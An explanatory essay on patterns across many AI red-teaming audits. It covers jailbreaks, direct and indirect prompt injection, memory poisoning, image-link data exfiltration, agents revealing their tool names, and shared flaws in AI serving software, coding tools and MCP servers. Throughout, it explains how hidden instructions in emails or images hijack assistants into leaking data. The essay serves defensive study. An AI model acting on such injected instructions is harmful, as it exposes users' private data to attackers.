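# What Patterns Across Many AI Red-Teaming Exercises Reveal That Single Audits Miss

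## What is a red-teaming portfolio, and what can it show that one audit cannot?

AI red teaming means testing an AI system for failures by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user who runs into trouble. An audit is one bounded red-teaming exercise on one product, together with its report. A portfolio is all the audits that one team, institute or contest has carried out on different products. An audit shows what went wrong in one product and how to repair it, and a portfolio can also show whether the same failure occurs in other products and whether two products that look equally safe would break under the same attack.

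*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought red teams into computer security in the 1980s. The practice later spread to generative AI, and less than a year after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

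Practitioners still do not agree on what red teaming covers. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as "a structured testing effort, often adopting adversarial methods" to find flaws in an AI system, which leaves nearly everything else about the effort open. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises and found that they differed in their goals, kinds of testers and disclosure rules. The organisers published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only half of the cases. The paper also repeats an older warning from security researchers that red teaming "is not an audit", because people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. The warning concerns audits done as compliance checks, and a bounded examination of one product need not be a compliance check.

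### An email assistant

A hypothetical example is an email assistant that a small company sells to offices. It reads the user's inbox, summarises messages, drafts replies and sends them. It uses a language model, a network trained on text, which the company rents from a larger developer. The system also includes the connection to the mailbox, the company's standing instructions to the model, a filter on outgoing mail, and the permissions that determine what the assistant may send without asking. The assistant is an agent because it takes actions through tools rather than only answering questions.

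Testing the model is a poor substitute for testing the system. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), based on their work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues point out that an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product, while testers who ignore filters and databases will miss weaknesses in them. Majumdar and colleagues think that most AI red teaming makes this mistake by focusing too narrowly on the model.

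Suppose a tester sends the user an email that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant forwards a confidential message to the tester. The record of this failure, with the steps that produced it, is a finding. The weakness is the property of the system that made the failure possible, in this case that the assistant acts on instructions in mail from strangers. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish the weakness from its impact, here the leaked message. One weakness can have many impacts, so the same assistant might also delete an invoice or send a false reply.

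A root cause is the underlying fault whose removal would prevent a whole group of findings. How deep to look for it is often a matter of judgement. The company let the assistant forward mail without asking. Withdrawing that permission would stop this leak and every other leak by unapproved forwarding, but it would not prevent the invoice from being deleted. A deeper fault is that the model cannot reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's text. Removing that fault would prevent far more findings, but the company has no way to do it.

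Testers can find some failures without playing an attacker. For example, a tester playing an ordinary office worker could discover that the assistant leaves a deadline out of its summary, causing the user to miss it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Two kinds of attack appear throughout the literature. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse, such as when a user coaxes the email assistant into writing a fraudulent letter. Prompt injection uses instructions to hijack a model, exploiting the way developers join their own instructions and outside text into one input.

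In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types the hijacking instructions into the assistant. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides them in material the assistant will read, such as an email, web page or shared document, and the user is usually the victim. NIST distinguishes the two by whether the attacker controls the questions put to the system or a resource it uses. Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, since an attacker can use an injection to deliver a jailbreak.

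David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is so hard to fix. SQL injection is an old attack in which a web form passes commands to a database. Programmers can stop it because database software can mark some text as data that it must never execute. A language model has no such marking, and it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a tool to score job applications, and a candidate hides an instruction in a CV. Training and filters make such attacks harder, but he doubts that they will ever remove the risk, and he advises developers to limit what a hijacked system can do.

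### How red teaming differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed test that evaluators run on many models. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual form as a static dataset with the same tasks for every model and often a ranking. A benchmark for email assistants might present the same 500 messages, some with hidden instructions, to twenty products and count the failures. A red team given one of those products would start from what that product does. A tester might notice that calendar invitations bypass the filter and spend the rest of the week testing them.

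The benchmark gives a cleaner comparison, but it can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. This is the main reason Bullwinkel and colleagues give for distinguishing red teaming from benchmarking. In one of their operations, the testers wanted to know whether a model could run a telephone scam. They jailbroke it, connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software, and had a working demonstration of an automated scammer. Once a red team has described such a harm, others can write a benchmark for it.

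*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that automation blurs the boundary between red-teaming and benchmarking, because a tool that runs thousands of prepared attacks on a model is close to a benchmark. But when testers tailor their attacks to each product's peculiarities, adding more audits does not turn a portfolio into a benchmark. A hundred audits may be a hundred different tests, so nobody can infer a trend from their totals without first checking what each team tried.

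Five kinds of pattern nevertheless need several audits:

- recurrence, the same weakness in product after product;
- typicality, whether one product resembles the rest;
- common cause, one fault behind findings in different products;
- joint failure, several products breaking under the same attacks;
- gaps, the things that nobody has tested.

### Recurrence and typicality

Suppose that 5% of all email assistants have a certain weakness. An auditor who picks one assistant at random has a 5% chance of picking one with the weakness. A team that picks 100 at random has about a 99.4% chance of picking at least one with it, because the chance that all 100 are free of it is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%.

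A pattern requires more than one sighting, though, and testers sometimes miss a weakness that is present. If they miss it half the time, the 5% in the calculation becomes 2.5%. This lowers the chance of finding the weakness once, and lowers the chance of finding it a second time even more.

| | Found in the one product audited | Found in at least one of 100 | Found in at least two of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
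| Testers always notice it | 5% | 99.4% | 96.3% |
| Testers notice it half the time | 2.5% | 92.0% | 71.7% |

Even the lower row is optimistic, because it assumes that misses are independent, whereas testers' blind spots tend to repeat. Feffer and colleagues describe crowdworkers on a time limit who repeatedly produced the same kind of harm because it was easy. A team with that habit could audit 100 products and miss a weakness that is harder to trigger in all of them. Real teams also don't choose products at random, so the share of their products with a weakness may differ from the share in the market.

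The same arithmetic limits what a buyer can learn about typical products from one audit. If the audited assistant has the weakness, the weakness may still be rare or universal, because any true share from 5% upwards would produce that result at least one time in twenty. A clean audit is no more informative, because even if 95% of assistants had the weakness, one random pick in twenty would be free of it. By the same one-in-twenty standard, 100 clean audits rule out any share above about 3%, provided that the testers picked assistants at random and missed nothing.

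### Common cause

The company behind the email assistant also sells a meeting summariser and a helpdesk bot, and all three leak data. An audit of the assistant alone can locate the fault within it, but can't show whether the other products have the same fault. With an audit of each product, the company can look for what the leaking ones share. If only the two products that run on the rented model leaked, and the third ran on another model, the company would suspect the rented model. If the leaking products share only the mailbox connection, the connection is the more likely cause.

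Such links are likely, because a few large models support many products. NIST warns that the vulnerabilities of one such model can affect a wide range of applications built on it. But systems that share a component won't necessarily fail in the same way. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether systems with common components fail the same people. Systems that shared training data were reliably more likely to do so. Results were mixed for systems that shared a large underlying model, and depended heavily on how developers had adapted the model to its task.

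Failures that look different can also share a cause. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and examined the faults by hand. Programs with different patterns of failure often had the same root cause. An organisation that counts each kind of failure as a separate problem may therefore overestimate how many problems it has.

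### Joint failure

Suppose a tester tries the same 1,000 attacks on two email assistants, and each assistant fails on 100 of them, or 10%. If the failures are independent, meaning that one assistant's failure on an attack doesn't make the other's more or less likely, both will fail on about 10 attacks, or 1% (10% of 10%). If the assistants share a flaw, the same 100 attacks may defeat both, for a joint failure rate of 10%. Separate audits would report a 10% failure rate for each assistant in either case. Someone would need both sets of results, attack by attack, to tell the two cases apart.

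This matters a lot to a company that uses the second assistant to check the first one's outgoing mail, because it might expect 1% of attacks to get through and find that 10% do.

The joint rate, at which both systems fail together, cannot exceed the smaller of their two failure rates, and it equals the product of those rates if the failures are independent. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example with error rates of 10% and 5%, where independent errors coincide 0.5% of the time and fully shared errors coincide 5% of the time. The joint rate can also fall below the product if each system happens to resist what defeats the other.

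To put a number on the overlap, Bommasani and colleagues divide the observed rate of joint failure by the expected rate:

ratio = (share of cases on which all systems fail) ÷ (product of the systems' separate failure rates)

A ratio of 1 means that the systems fail together as often as independence predicts, and a ratio above 1 means they do so more often. Bommasani and colleagues were thinking of a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects, but the formula applies equally well to attacks. For the two email assistants, the ratio is 1 in the independent case and 10 in the shared one. With two systems, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the larger failure rate. If two assistants each fail half the time, the maximum is therefore 2, which would mean their failures overlap completely. If they each fail 10% of the time, a ratio of 2 would mean fairly little overlap, so the ratio should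 always be reported with the failure rates.

Software engineers made this comparison in the Knight–Leveson experiment of 1986, in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence program. The programs failed on the same test cases more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs written by AI agents and a million test cases. The programs failed on about 387 cases each on average, or 0.04%, so most would have looked nearly perfect if tested alone. But two or more failed together on 429 cases, 3.7 times the roughly 115 expected if their failures were independent. A few families of bugs recurred across different models and programming languages, many of them where the specification was difficult or ambiguous, so the shared failures came partly from the task itself. Combining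 programs still reduced failures, to an average of about 131 cases for groups of three that decided by majority vote.

It is doubtful that language models err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Separate measurements are needed to show how often an attack made for one company's model works on another's.

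A high ratio does not prove a shared flaw, because a strong attack can beat both assistants independently. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 attacks each have an even chance of beating each assistant, independently of the other, and that the remaining 800 never work. Each assistant again fails on 10%, but both fail on 5%, so the ratio is 5 even though neither has inherited anything from the other. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) likewise found that the difficulty of the cases explains part of the joint failure among commercial systems. Testers therefore need a baseline that accounts for attack strength, and using one can change the conclusion. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), defences against jailbreaks appeared to share weaknesses until the analysis compared them with repeated runs of the same attack on an undefended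 model.

### Gaps

Red teams generally aim for coverage, which *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes as a comprehensive view of all the ways a system could do harm. No single audit achieves it, and an omission in one report may be sensible. The team that audited the email assistant, for example, had a week and left out attachments. But if forty teams audited forty email assistants and all left out attachments, their shared omission is a finding about the field that no single team could have made.

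Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, carried out this kind of search on evaluation reports in general. They read 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Only 8.06% of the developers' reports (about 15) covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content, and outsiders rarely covered them either. Outsiders concentrated on models from the United States and China, probably because these are the most popular. The count includes only what developers published, so some may have examined working conditions without publishing the results, and a buyer can't tell them from developers who never looked.

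### What one deep audit does better

A portfolio does not replace close work on a single product. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which testers scanned the services of a video-processing application and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video-handling component. The testers then built a malicious video file that made the application send back details of internal resources. The developers responded by updating FFmpeg and moving it into an isolated environment with no network access. A table of 100 audits might list this case only as "outdated component", which would not give developers enough detail to fix the problem.

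Some context is lost in the same way. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that a model may be far more dangerous when it summarises patients' records than when it helps people write fiction. Similarly, the email assistant's tendency to forward messages matters more in a law firm than in a bowling club. Only testers who know the setting can judge how serious a failure is. They can also repeat an attack to learn how often it works. A single success doesn't show this, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

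A portfolio depends on auditors taking the time to record more than the outcome of each failure. If the auditors of two email assistants each write down only that mail leaked, no later comparison can establish whether the same weakness caused both leaks.

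## Which weaknesses turn up in product after product, and why?

Between 2021 and October 2024, Microsoft's AI red team carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products, from which Bullwinkel and colleagues drew eight lessons. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (assistants inside other software). The team started with ordinary application security, and as language models spread, it also looked increasingly for harmful content. Several of the lessons concern what these very different products had in common.

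### What Microsoft's testers kept seeing

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic attacks often worked as well as gradient-based methods, and sometimes better. Researchers like gradient-based methods, which use a model's internal mathematics to calculate which changes to an input will push the output toward what the attacker wants. But these methods need a lot of computing and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't give. In one operation, the team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but it often complied when the team wrote the malicious instructions on top of an image.

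The outdated FFmpeg component in the video-processing application had a different kind of fault, server-side request forgery, which lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. A video website with no AI could have had the same fault, and an update fixed it. The image attack exploited a gap in the model's safety training. Any product that passes users' images to that model may have the same gap, and until somebody trains a better model, the product's developers can only add filters around it.

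Many of the team's attacks combined several weaknesses. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify internal Python functions. They then used an indirect injection to make the system write a script that ran those functions and sent out private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack, because the attack depended on the functions, the ability to run code and a way to send data out of the system.

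Ordinary software faults also persisted, such as outdated components, unchecked input and passwords in source code. According to the abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 Microsoft talk at BlueHat India on the same work, prompt injection gets all the attention while traditional security failures are "still top billing". The abstract's examples include credentials in the source code of a Copilot product.

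Public vulnerability records show the same pattern. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, examined AI-related CVEs, which are entries in the public list of software vulnerabilities. Among the 664 entries with a recorded type of weakness, the most common was cross-site scripting (62), in which an attacker's code runs in another person's browser, followed by code injection (45) and unsafe unpacking of data (38). All three are older than language models. But the CVE list suits ordinary software faults much better than prompt injection, so these faults would probably rank highly even if prompt injection were more common in practice.

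Some of the harm reached people who weren't attacking anything. Microsoft's testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot would respond, including one who had lost a loved one and one who spoke of self-harm. They also asked an image generator for scenes with "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying either one's gender, sent each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user triggers it by accident than when an attacker extracts it on purpose. They add that most safety research assumes an attacker.

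In tests of several sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. The BlueHat abstract reports that smaller models resisted jailbreaks better than larger ones.

Bullwinkel and colleagues chart the mix of products and the yearly share of operations that looked for safety or security problems, but they don't count findings by weakness. They don't report how many products had an outdated component, for example, or how many followed instructions hidden in a document. Their lessons are therefore the judgement of experienced testers rather than measured frequencies. "Still top billing" could mean that ordinary faults were the most common, the most damaging or the most neglected. The paper is good evidence that these failures occur in real products and that people who had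 tested a hundred products thought the failures worth warning about. A buyer can't use it to work out whether 10% or 60% of copilots have a particular weakness.

### A year of attacks on agents

In June 2026, Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* described the weaknesses that recurred in another twelve months of testing, this time on deployed agents. The company used the results to revise its list of the ways agents fail.

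Indirect prompt injection was the most reliable attack. Testers often combined it with memory poisoning, in which the injected instructions plant something in the agent's long-term memory. If the email assistant keeps notes about its user between sessions, a hidden instruction in one message could make it record that a stranger's address belongs to the company's accountant. Even if the user deleted the message that afternoon, the assistant would still have the note the following week, so the attacker would not need to repeat the injection.

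Contamination can also build up within a single session. An attacker introduces material early on that biases what the agent does many steps later. Neither the material nor any later step looks clearly wrong on its own, so a filter that checks each step separately is likely to miss the problem. Detecting it requires analyzing the whole session, and Microsoft found that most of the systems didn't do this.

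The agents also disclosed internal details, such as the names of their tools and the structure of their standing instructions, often when testers simply asked. When a simple chatbot reveals its instructions, the main harm is embarrassment. But an attacker can use an agent's tool names and settings to learn what the agent can do and how to make it do it, and many of the most damaging attacks in Microsoft's tests depended on such details. Human approval, a safeguard many agents rely on, also failed often.

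These problems overlap a good deal. Memory poisoning usually began with an indirect injection, and session contamination also depends on an agent giving too much weight to external text. Disclosure is partly separate, since a direct question was often enough to elicit it.

As in the earlier paper, the frequencies are given in words rather than numbers. Microsoft reports that injection and memory poisoning occurred at "high frequency", but doesn't give the number of engagements or the share in which each attack worked.

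### Where other testers agree

The AI red team at the chipmaker NVIDIA has assessed dozens of AI applications before release. In October 2025, NVIDIA published the team's three most significant findings in *Practical LLM Security Advice from the NVIDIA AI Red Team*.

One recurring weakness is that applications run code written by a model without isolating it properly. A developer may do this to let the application draw charts or do calculations. An attacker who can inject a prompt can then choose the code, and may gain control of the whole application. NVIDIA advises developers to match the model's answer to a fixed list of permitted functions, or to run the code in a sealed environment.

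Another weakness involved retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application searches a store of documents and adds the results to the model's input. The team often found that users could see documents they had no right to read. Sometimes the permissions on the original documents were wrong. In other cases, the application had copied the documents using an access key that could open everything, or permission changes were slow to reach the copy. The team also found that too many people could write to the store. If the store includes a user's email, anyone who can email that user can get text into the model's input.

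NVIDIA's remaining finding was that applications display active links and images in a model's answers. An attacker can use an injection to make the model write an image link whose web address contains private data. When the user's browser loads the image, the data arrives in the attacker's server logs. Security researcher Johann Rehberger publicly described this problem in mid-2023, and NVIDIA's team was still finding it two years later.

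NVIDIA's earlier results were similar. In a conference talk about a year of the team's work, Richard Harang named insecure plugins and indirect prompt injection as two of the biggest problems, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia AI security architect discusses top threats to LLMs* (2024).

In both companies' accounts, an attack typically starts with outside text that reaches the model and does its damage through something the application allows the model's output to do. Microsoft's account of agents includes more about memory and long sessions, which many simpler applications don't have. NVIDIA gives no counts either, and the agreement between the two accounts is weaker evidence than two separate surveys would be, because red teams read about the same attacks and then probably look for them. The case for indirect injection as a general weakness is still strong, because David C's explanation,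 that a model can't reliably separate instructions from data, applies to any product that feeds untrusted text to a language model.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot matched 17 organisations that use generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms, but it can't independently confirm that any weakness recurs. The organisers chose not to seek access to the test results and instead pooled the participants' methods and lessons. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) also shows that the testers examined inaccuracy in 15 of the applications but security in only three.

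The pilot supports Microsoft's advice to test whole systems. The foundation found that applications can fail in more places than the models inside them, and that the setting determines which failures matter. At Changi General Hospital, for instance, the main worry was that a summary of medical reports would contain wrong facts or recommend the wrong follow-up. The pilot led to a continuing programme, and OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) gives its launch date as 7 July 2025.

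### Looking for the cause, layer by layer

A recurring failure may have the same cause in every product, or several causes that produce the same result. Root-cause analysis starts with one finding and looks for the conditions that made it possible. For AI products, it helps to look at five layers: the model, the application's own code, its permissions, the components it shares with other products, and the company's process for developing and checking its software.

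Suppose that the email assistant has the image problem that NVIDIA describes. An attacker sends an email with hidden instructions. The assistant retrieves the email while answering a question, and the model writes an image link that contains part of a confidential message. The user's browser loads the image and the message leaks. The company might find a fault at every layer:

| Layer | Fault behind the leak | Possible repair |
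|---|---|---|
| Model | It follows instructions in a stranger's email | Better training, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it |
| Application code | It displays images from any website | Display images only from approved sites |
| Permissions | Any sender can add text to the material the assistant searches | Keep outside email in a separate source |
| Shared component | Several products use the same unsafe display library | Correct the library |
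| Development process | Nobody checks new products for this known leak | Add the check before release |

The faults in the application code and the shared component could even be the same lines of code, but different people must correct them, and the fixes protect different numbers of products. Restricting images in the email assistant protects only that assistant, whereas correcting the library also protects the company's other products once they install the new version. A pre-release check can't undo the leak that has already happened, but it could prevent the next one in a product that doesn't use the library.

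Testers can find which faults matter by changing one layer at a time and repeating the attack. If the leak stops when the assistant refuses images from unknown sites, the attack depended on displaying those images. But the model may still be following the attacker's instructions and could leak the message another way.

Retests also need enough repetitions, because a language model's answers vary. If a repair did nothing, an attack that had worked 30% of the time would still fail ten times in a row about 3% of the time (0.7^10). An attack that had worked 10% of the time would do so about 35% of the time, and it would take 29 straight failures to bring that chance below 5%.

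Checking an application's intermediate steps can help testers locate a fault. An application at Changi General Hospital extracted key facts from medical reports and then recommended follow-up care. The testing firm Softserve compared the extracted facts with a correct set prepared by a human expert. It also ran the extracted facts through the decision tree in the standard medical guidelines and examined the resulting recommendation. If the facts are right but the application's recommendation is wrong, the fault lies after extraction. Such checks aren't always possible. In four of the pilot's 17 cases, testers had trouble because they couldn't see in detail what happened inside the application.

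The model layer is the hardest to analyse. In three of their five case studies, Bullwinkel and colleagues record the weakness as insufficient or improper safety training, and in the image-generator case as "model bias". These labels place the problem in the model but don't identify a precise fault. The FFmpeg case is the only one with a specific type of software weakness. Bullwinkel and colleagues say they often have little insight into why a particular prompt produced harmful content. Findings of "insufficient safety training" in two audits therefore don't establish a common cause, even if both audits tested the same model.

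### Three tests of a common cause

When a weakness appears in several products, an investigator can check whether the products share a component, whether the same attack works unchanged on all of them, and whether one fix removes the weakness from all of them.

The component check is the easiest but provides the weakest evidence, because software products share many components. The evidence is stronger when investigators can compare against a product without the suspected component, as with the company's three leaking products. The component's version and settings also matter, because developers may use it safely in one product and carelessly in another.

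If the same attack works unchanged on two products, that is better evidence of a shared fault, but a strong attack can also exploit unrelated faults, as with the two email assistants in the earlier example. Products that share a fault can also require slightly different attacks, perhaps because they store their settings in different places, so an attack that fails when reused on another product doesn't rule out a common cause.

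The repair test is usually the most convincing because it changes the suspected cause and shows what happens. The repair must be narrow, because a broad one such as cutting off a company's internet access would stop the email assistant, the meeting summariser and the helpdesk bot from leaking data to outsiders, whatever was wrong with each. Correcting a library that several products use may protect them all, but if each product contains its own copy of the faulty code, every copy needs correcting.

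### Copied code in AI serving software

In November 2025, the security software company Oligo Security reported an unsafe code pattern, called ShadowMQ, in software that companies use to run AI models and answer requests for them. It named six projects: Meta's Llama Stack, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server, Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, and the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The code accepted messages over a network without checking who had sent them, then unpacked the messages with pickle, a Python tool that can run code while unpacking data. Anyone who could reach the connection might be able to take control of the server.

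The projects used the same messaging library, ZeroMQ, with pickle. Neither was dangerous in every setting, but the way the projects combined them made them vulnerable. Developers had copied that combination from one project to another, sometimes line for line. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its server.

It is less clear where the fault began. The Hacker News (2025) placed the root cause in Meta's Llama framework, where Oligo first found the problem in 2024, but being found first doesn't show that Meta's code was the original. The copying that Oligo documents runs from vLLM to SGLang, and from those two to Modular.

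Oligo published recordings of working attacks on NVIDIA's and Modular's software. The main evidence for a common cause across all six projects is the similarity of their code, which is better evidence here than a shared attack would have been.

The projects used different fixes. Meta replaced pickle with a safer format based on JSON, and Modular switched to msgpack. NVIDIA added a check that each message is authentic, while vLLM made a newer, safe engine the default. When Oligo published its report, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve, a research project, was still vulnerable. Neither remaining problem had a CVE, so a search of the CVE list would have missed both.

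Although the ShadowMQ flaws had a common origin, installing Meta's correction would not fix the other servers, so an organisation that runs several of them would have to check each one.

### A trusted feature in AI coding tools

The following month, The Hacker News (2025) reported more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, which the security researcher Ari Marzouk had found over six months. Every tool Marzouk tested was vulnerable, including Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot. These tools put an agent inside a code editor or connect one to it.

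In each attack, a prompt injection took over the agent, the agent used a tool that needed no human approval, and that tool triggered a long-standing feature of the editor. In one case, the agent read a private file and then wrote a new file that referred to a template on the attacker's website. The editor fetched the template automatically, and the web request carried the private data. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* reported this behaviour in Visual Studio Code, JetBrains editors and Zed. Showing the user a preview of the proposed changes didn't stop the request.

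The component test explains only part of the pattern. Tools that share a base editor inherit its features, but JetBrains and Zed make different editors that have the same kind of feature. The results of the attack test are also mixed. The template attack worked in much the same way across editors, while an attack that ran code through the editor's settings had to change different files in different products.

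Vendors could block some of the attacks that ran code by withdrawing the agent's permission to change files without asking. But according to Tom's Hardware, the research concluded that nobody could eliminate the whole class of flaws in the short term, because the editors' designers hadn't planned for agents. Marzouk traces the problem to an assumption that old features are safe because they have been there for years. On that account, the common cause is a development process in which vendors added an agent without reconsidering what the rest of the editor would let it do.

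The number of CVEs is a poor guide to the number of underlying faults because it partly reflects how each vendor handled the report. The flaws Marzouk found received 24 CVEs, but the template attack alone received separate ones in Cursor, Roo Code and JetBrains Junie. The same attack received no CVE in GitHub Copilot or Kiro.dev, and Claude Code's vendor responded with a security warning.

### Ninety-nine vulnerabilities and one protocol

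Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), released in November 2024, is a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. A company that wants agents to use its calendar, for example, can offer an MCP server, and an agent connects to it through an MCP client. Microsoft reports 99 CVEs for MCP-related software in 2025.

Other researchers get different totals. Girnus and colleagues count 95 for the same year. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) began with 119 candidate CVE records and kept only 24 after three rounds of filtering, partly because "MCP" also stands for other things. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found 116 entries and judged that 35 directly concerned open-source MCP servers. Adding security advisories and reported issues from the code-sharing site GitHub brought its total to 53 vulnerabilities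 in 45 servers. These studies cover different periods and kinds of software, and the figure of 99 depends heavily on what counts as MCP-related.

The vulnerabilities resemble one another. Girnus and colleagues classify more than 60% of them as injection flaws, in which software treats outside text as a command or code. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a post by a company that sells MCP security software, credits a similar estimate for the 99 CVEs to Arve Kjoelen, a former security chief at McAfee. A plausible reason is that an MCP server turns a model's requests into actions, and a developer can easily do that by passing text to the operating system without checking it.

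Products can have the same type of weakness without sharing a component, because two developers can make the same mistake in servers that have no code in common. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* found flaws in servers, clients and the software kits that developers use to build them. A list of CVEs also doesn't show whether one attack would work on all the products, or whether one change would protect them. This evidence doesn't establish a single cause for the 99 CVEs, though many of them probably arose because developers faced the same task and took the same shortcut.

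A smaller group of weaknesses more plausibly shares a common cause. In April 2026, OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* traced vulnerabilities in ten products to a feature of Anthropic's official MCP software kits. The feature starts a program on the user's computer to run a local MCP server. An attacker who can influence the settings that name the program can choose what runs. OX, which sells security software, reports that it executed commands on six live platforms.

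The products in this group share a component, or at least its design, which Anthropic repeated in several programming languages. The same attack didn't work unchanged on all of them. The attacks all led to the same dangerous step, but some got there through a web interface, others through a prompt injection, and one by getting around a list of approved commands.

OX argues that one change to the official kits, such as a list of permitted commands, would protect every product that depends on them. Anthropic declined to make the change, so nobody has tested this claim. By OX's account, Anthropic called the behaviour expected and held that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to the kits. The two companies therefore disagree about whether the fault lies in the shared component or in the application code.

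Both positions have merit. OX lists three of the ten products as patched, which shows that developers can fix the problem in their own products, and it advises them to keep users' input out of these settings. A product that already does so is presumably much safer than the headline figure of 200,000 servers implies. But several developers made the same mistake, and with a safer default they wouldn't have had to notice it. OX's ten products can't account for the 99 CVEs of 2025, because all but one of them have CVE numbers from 2026.

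Some problems with MCP come from permissions. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an earlier scan of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, most of which lacked OAuth, a common method of controlling access. The paper's own researchers fully tested 414 of 640 live servers, and 68 of the vulnerabilities they found were entered in GitHub's advisory database. *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* reports that many of the largest MCP-related breaches involved no classic coding error. The systems worked as designed, but they gave too much access to a model that couldn't distinguish trusted instructions from malicious ones.

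AI-written code may be another common cause. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser analysed more than 19,000 open-source MCP server projects and found signs of AI involvement in at least 20% of them. To show that AI was responsible for the vulnerabilities, researchers would also have to find more faults in AI-written servers than in comparable servers written by people. Oligo observes that code-generating tools tend to repeat common examples, whether or not the examples are safe. If the tools spread faults this way, those faults will be harder to trace than ShadowMQ was, because code from a model doesn't usually come with a note like "Adapted from vLLM".

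## How are findings sorted, and when are two of them the same?

To look for a common cause across many audits, someone must first group the related findings. This is hard with free-text reports because testers use different words for the same thing. For example, most researchers use the term "indirect prompt injection," but Bullwinkel and colleagues call the same attack a "cross-prompt injection attack" in their paper, and the same team calls it "cross-domain prompt injection" in later work. A search for one of these names would miss findings filed under the others.

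Reports also differ in what they count as one finding. If ten slightly different emails all make the email assistant leak a message, one tester may report one finding and another may report ten. If the tester doesn't record whether the malicious instructions came from the user or from an email, nobody can work it out a year later.

Public collections of attacks have the same problem. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) surveyed more than 20 public datasets of prompt injections and found that none used a standard set of categories. Some label each text only as an attack or not, while others give free-form names for the technique.

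### Microsoft's recording scheme

Microsoft's AI red team breaks each finding into the same parts. The table applies its scheme to the email assistant's leak.

| Field | What it records | Entry for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or product under test | The assistant, with its mailbox connection, filter and permissions |
| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A scammer who knows the user's address |
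| Tactics | The broad stages of the attack | Get instructions into the assistant's input, then get data out |
| Techniques | The method used at each stage | Indirect prompt injection, then forwarding by email |
| Procedure | The steps needed to repeat it | Send an email with hidden text that asks for the latest confidential message, then wait for the user to request a summary |
| Weakness | What made the attack possible | The assistant obeys instructions in strangers' mail and forwards messages without asking |
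| Impact | The resulting harm | The scammer receives a confidential message |

The actor doesn't have to be hostile. When the assistant leaves a deadline out of its summary, the actor is an ordinary office worker, the procedure is a set of messages and a request, and the impact is a missed deadline. The technique field can stay empty because nobody attacked anything. One finding can have several weaknesses, as the leak does, and one weakness may need several repairs.

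The team labels tactics and techniques with standard codes where it can. The codes come from two catalogues kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. ATT&CK covers attacks on computer systems in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI. A search by code doesn't depend on the tester's choice of words.

How a finding is sorted still depends on which code the tester chooses. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the text-on-image attack as a jailbreak, but its record has the ATLAS code for prompt injection. The telephone-scam case has the jailbreak code. In both cases, the testers played a hostile user who got a model to do something it should have refused, but a count of jailbreaks by code would include only one of them.

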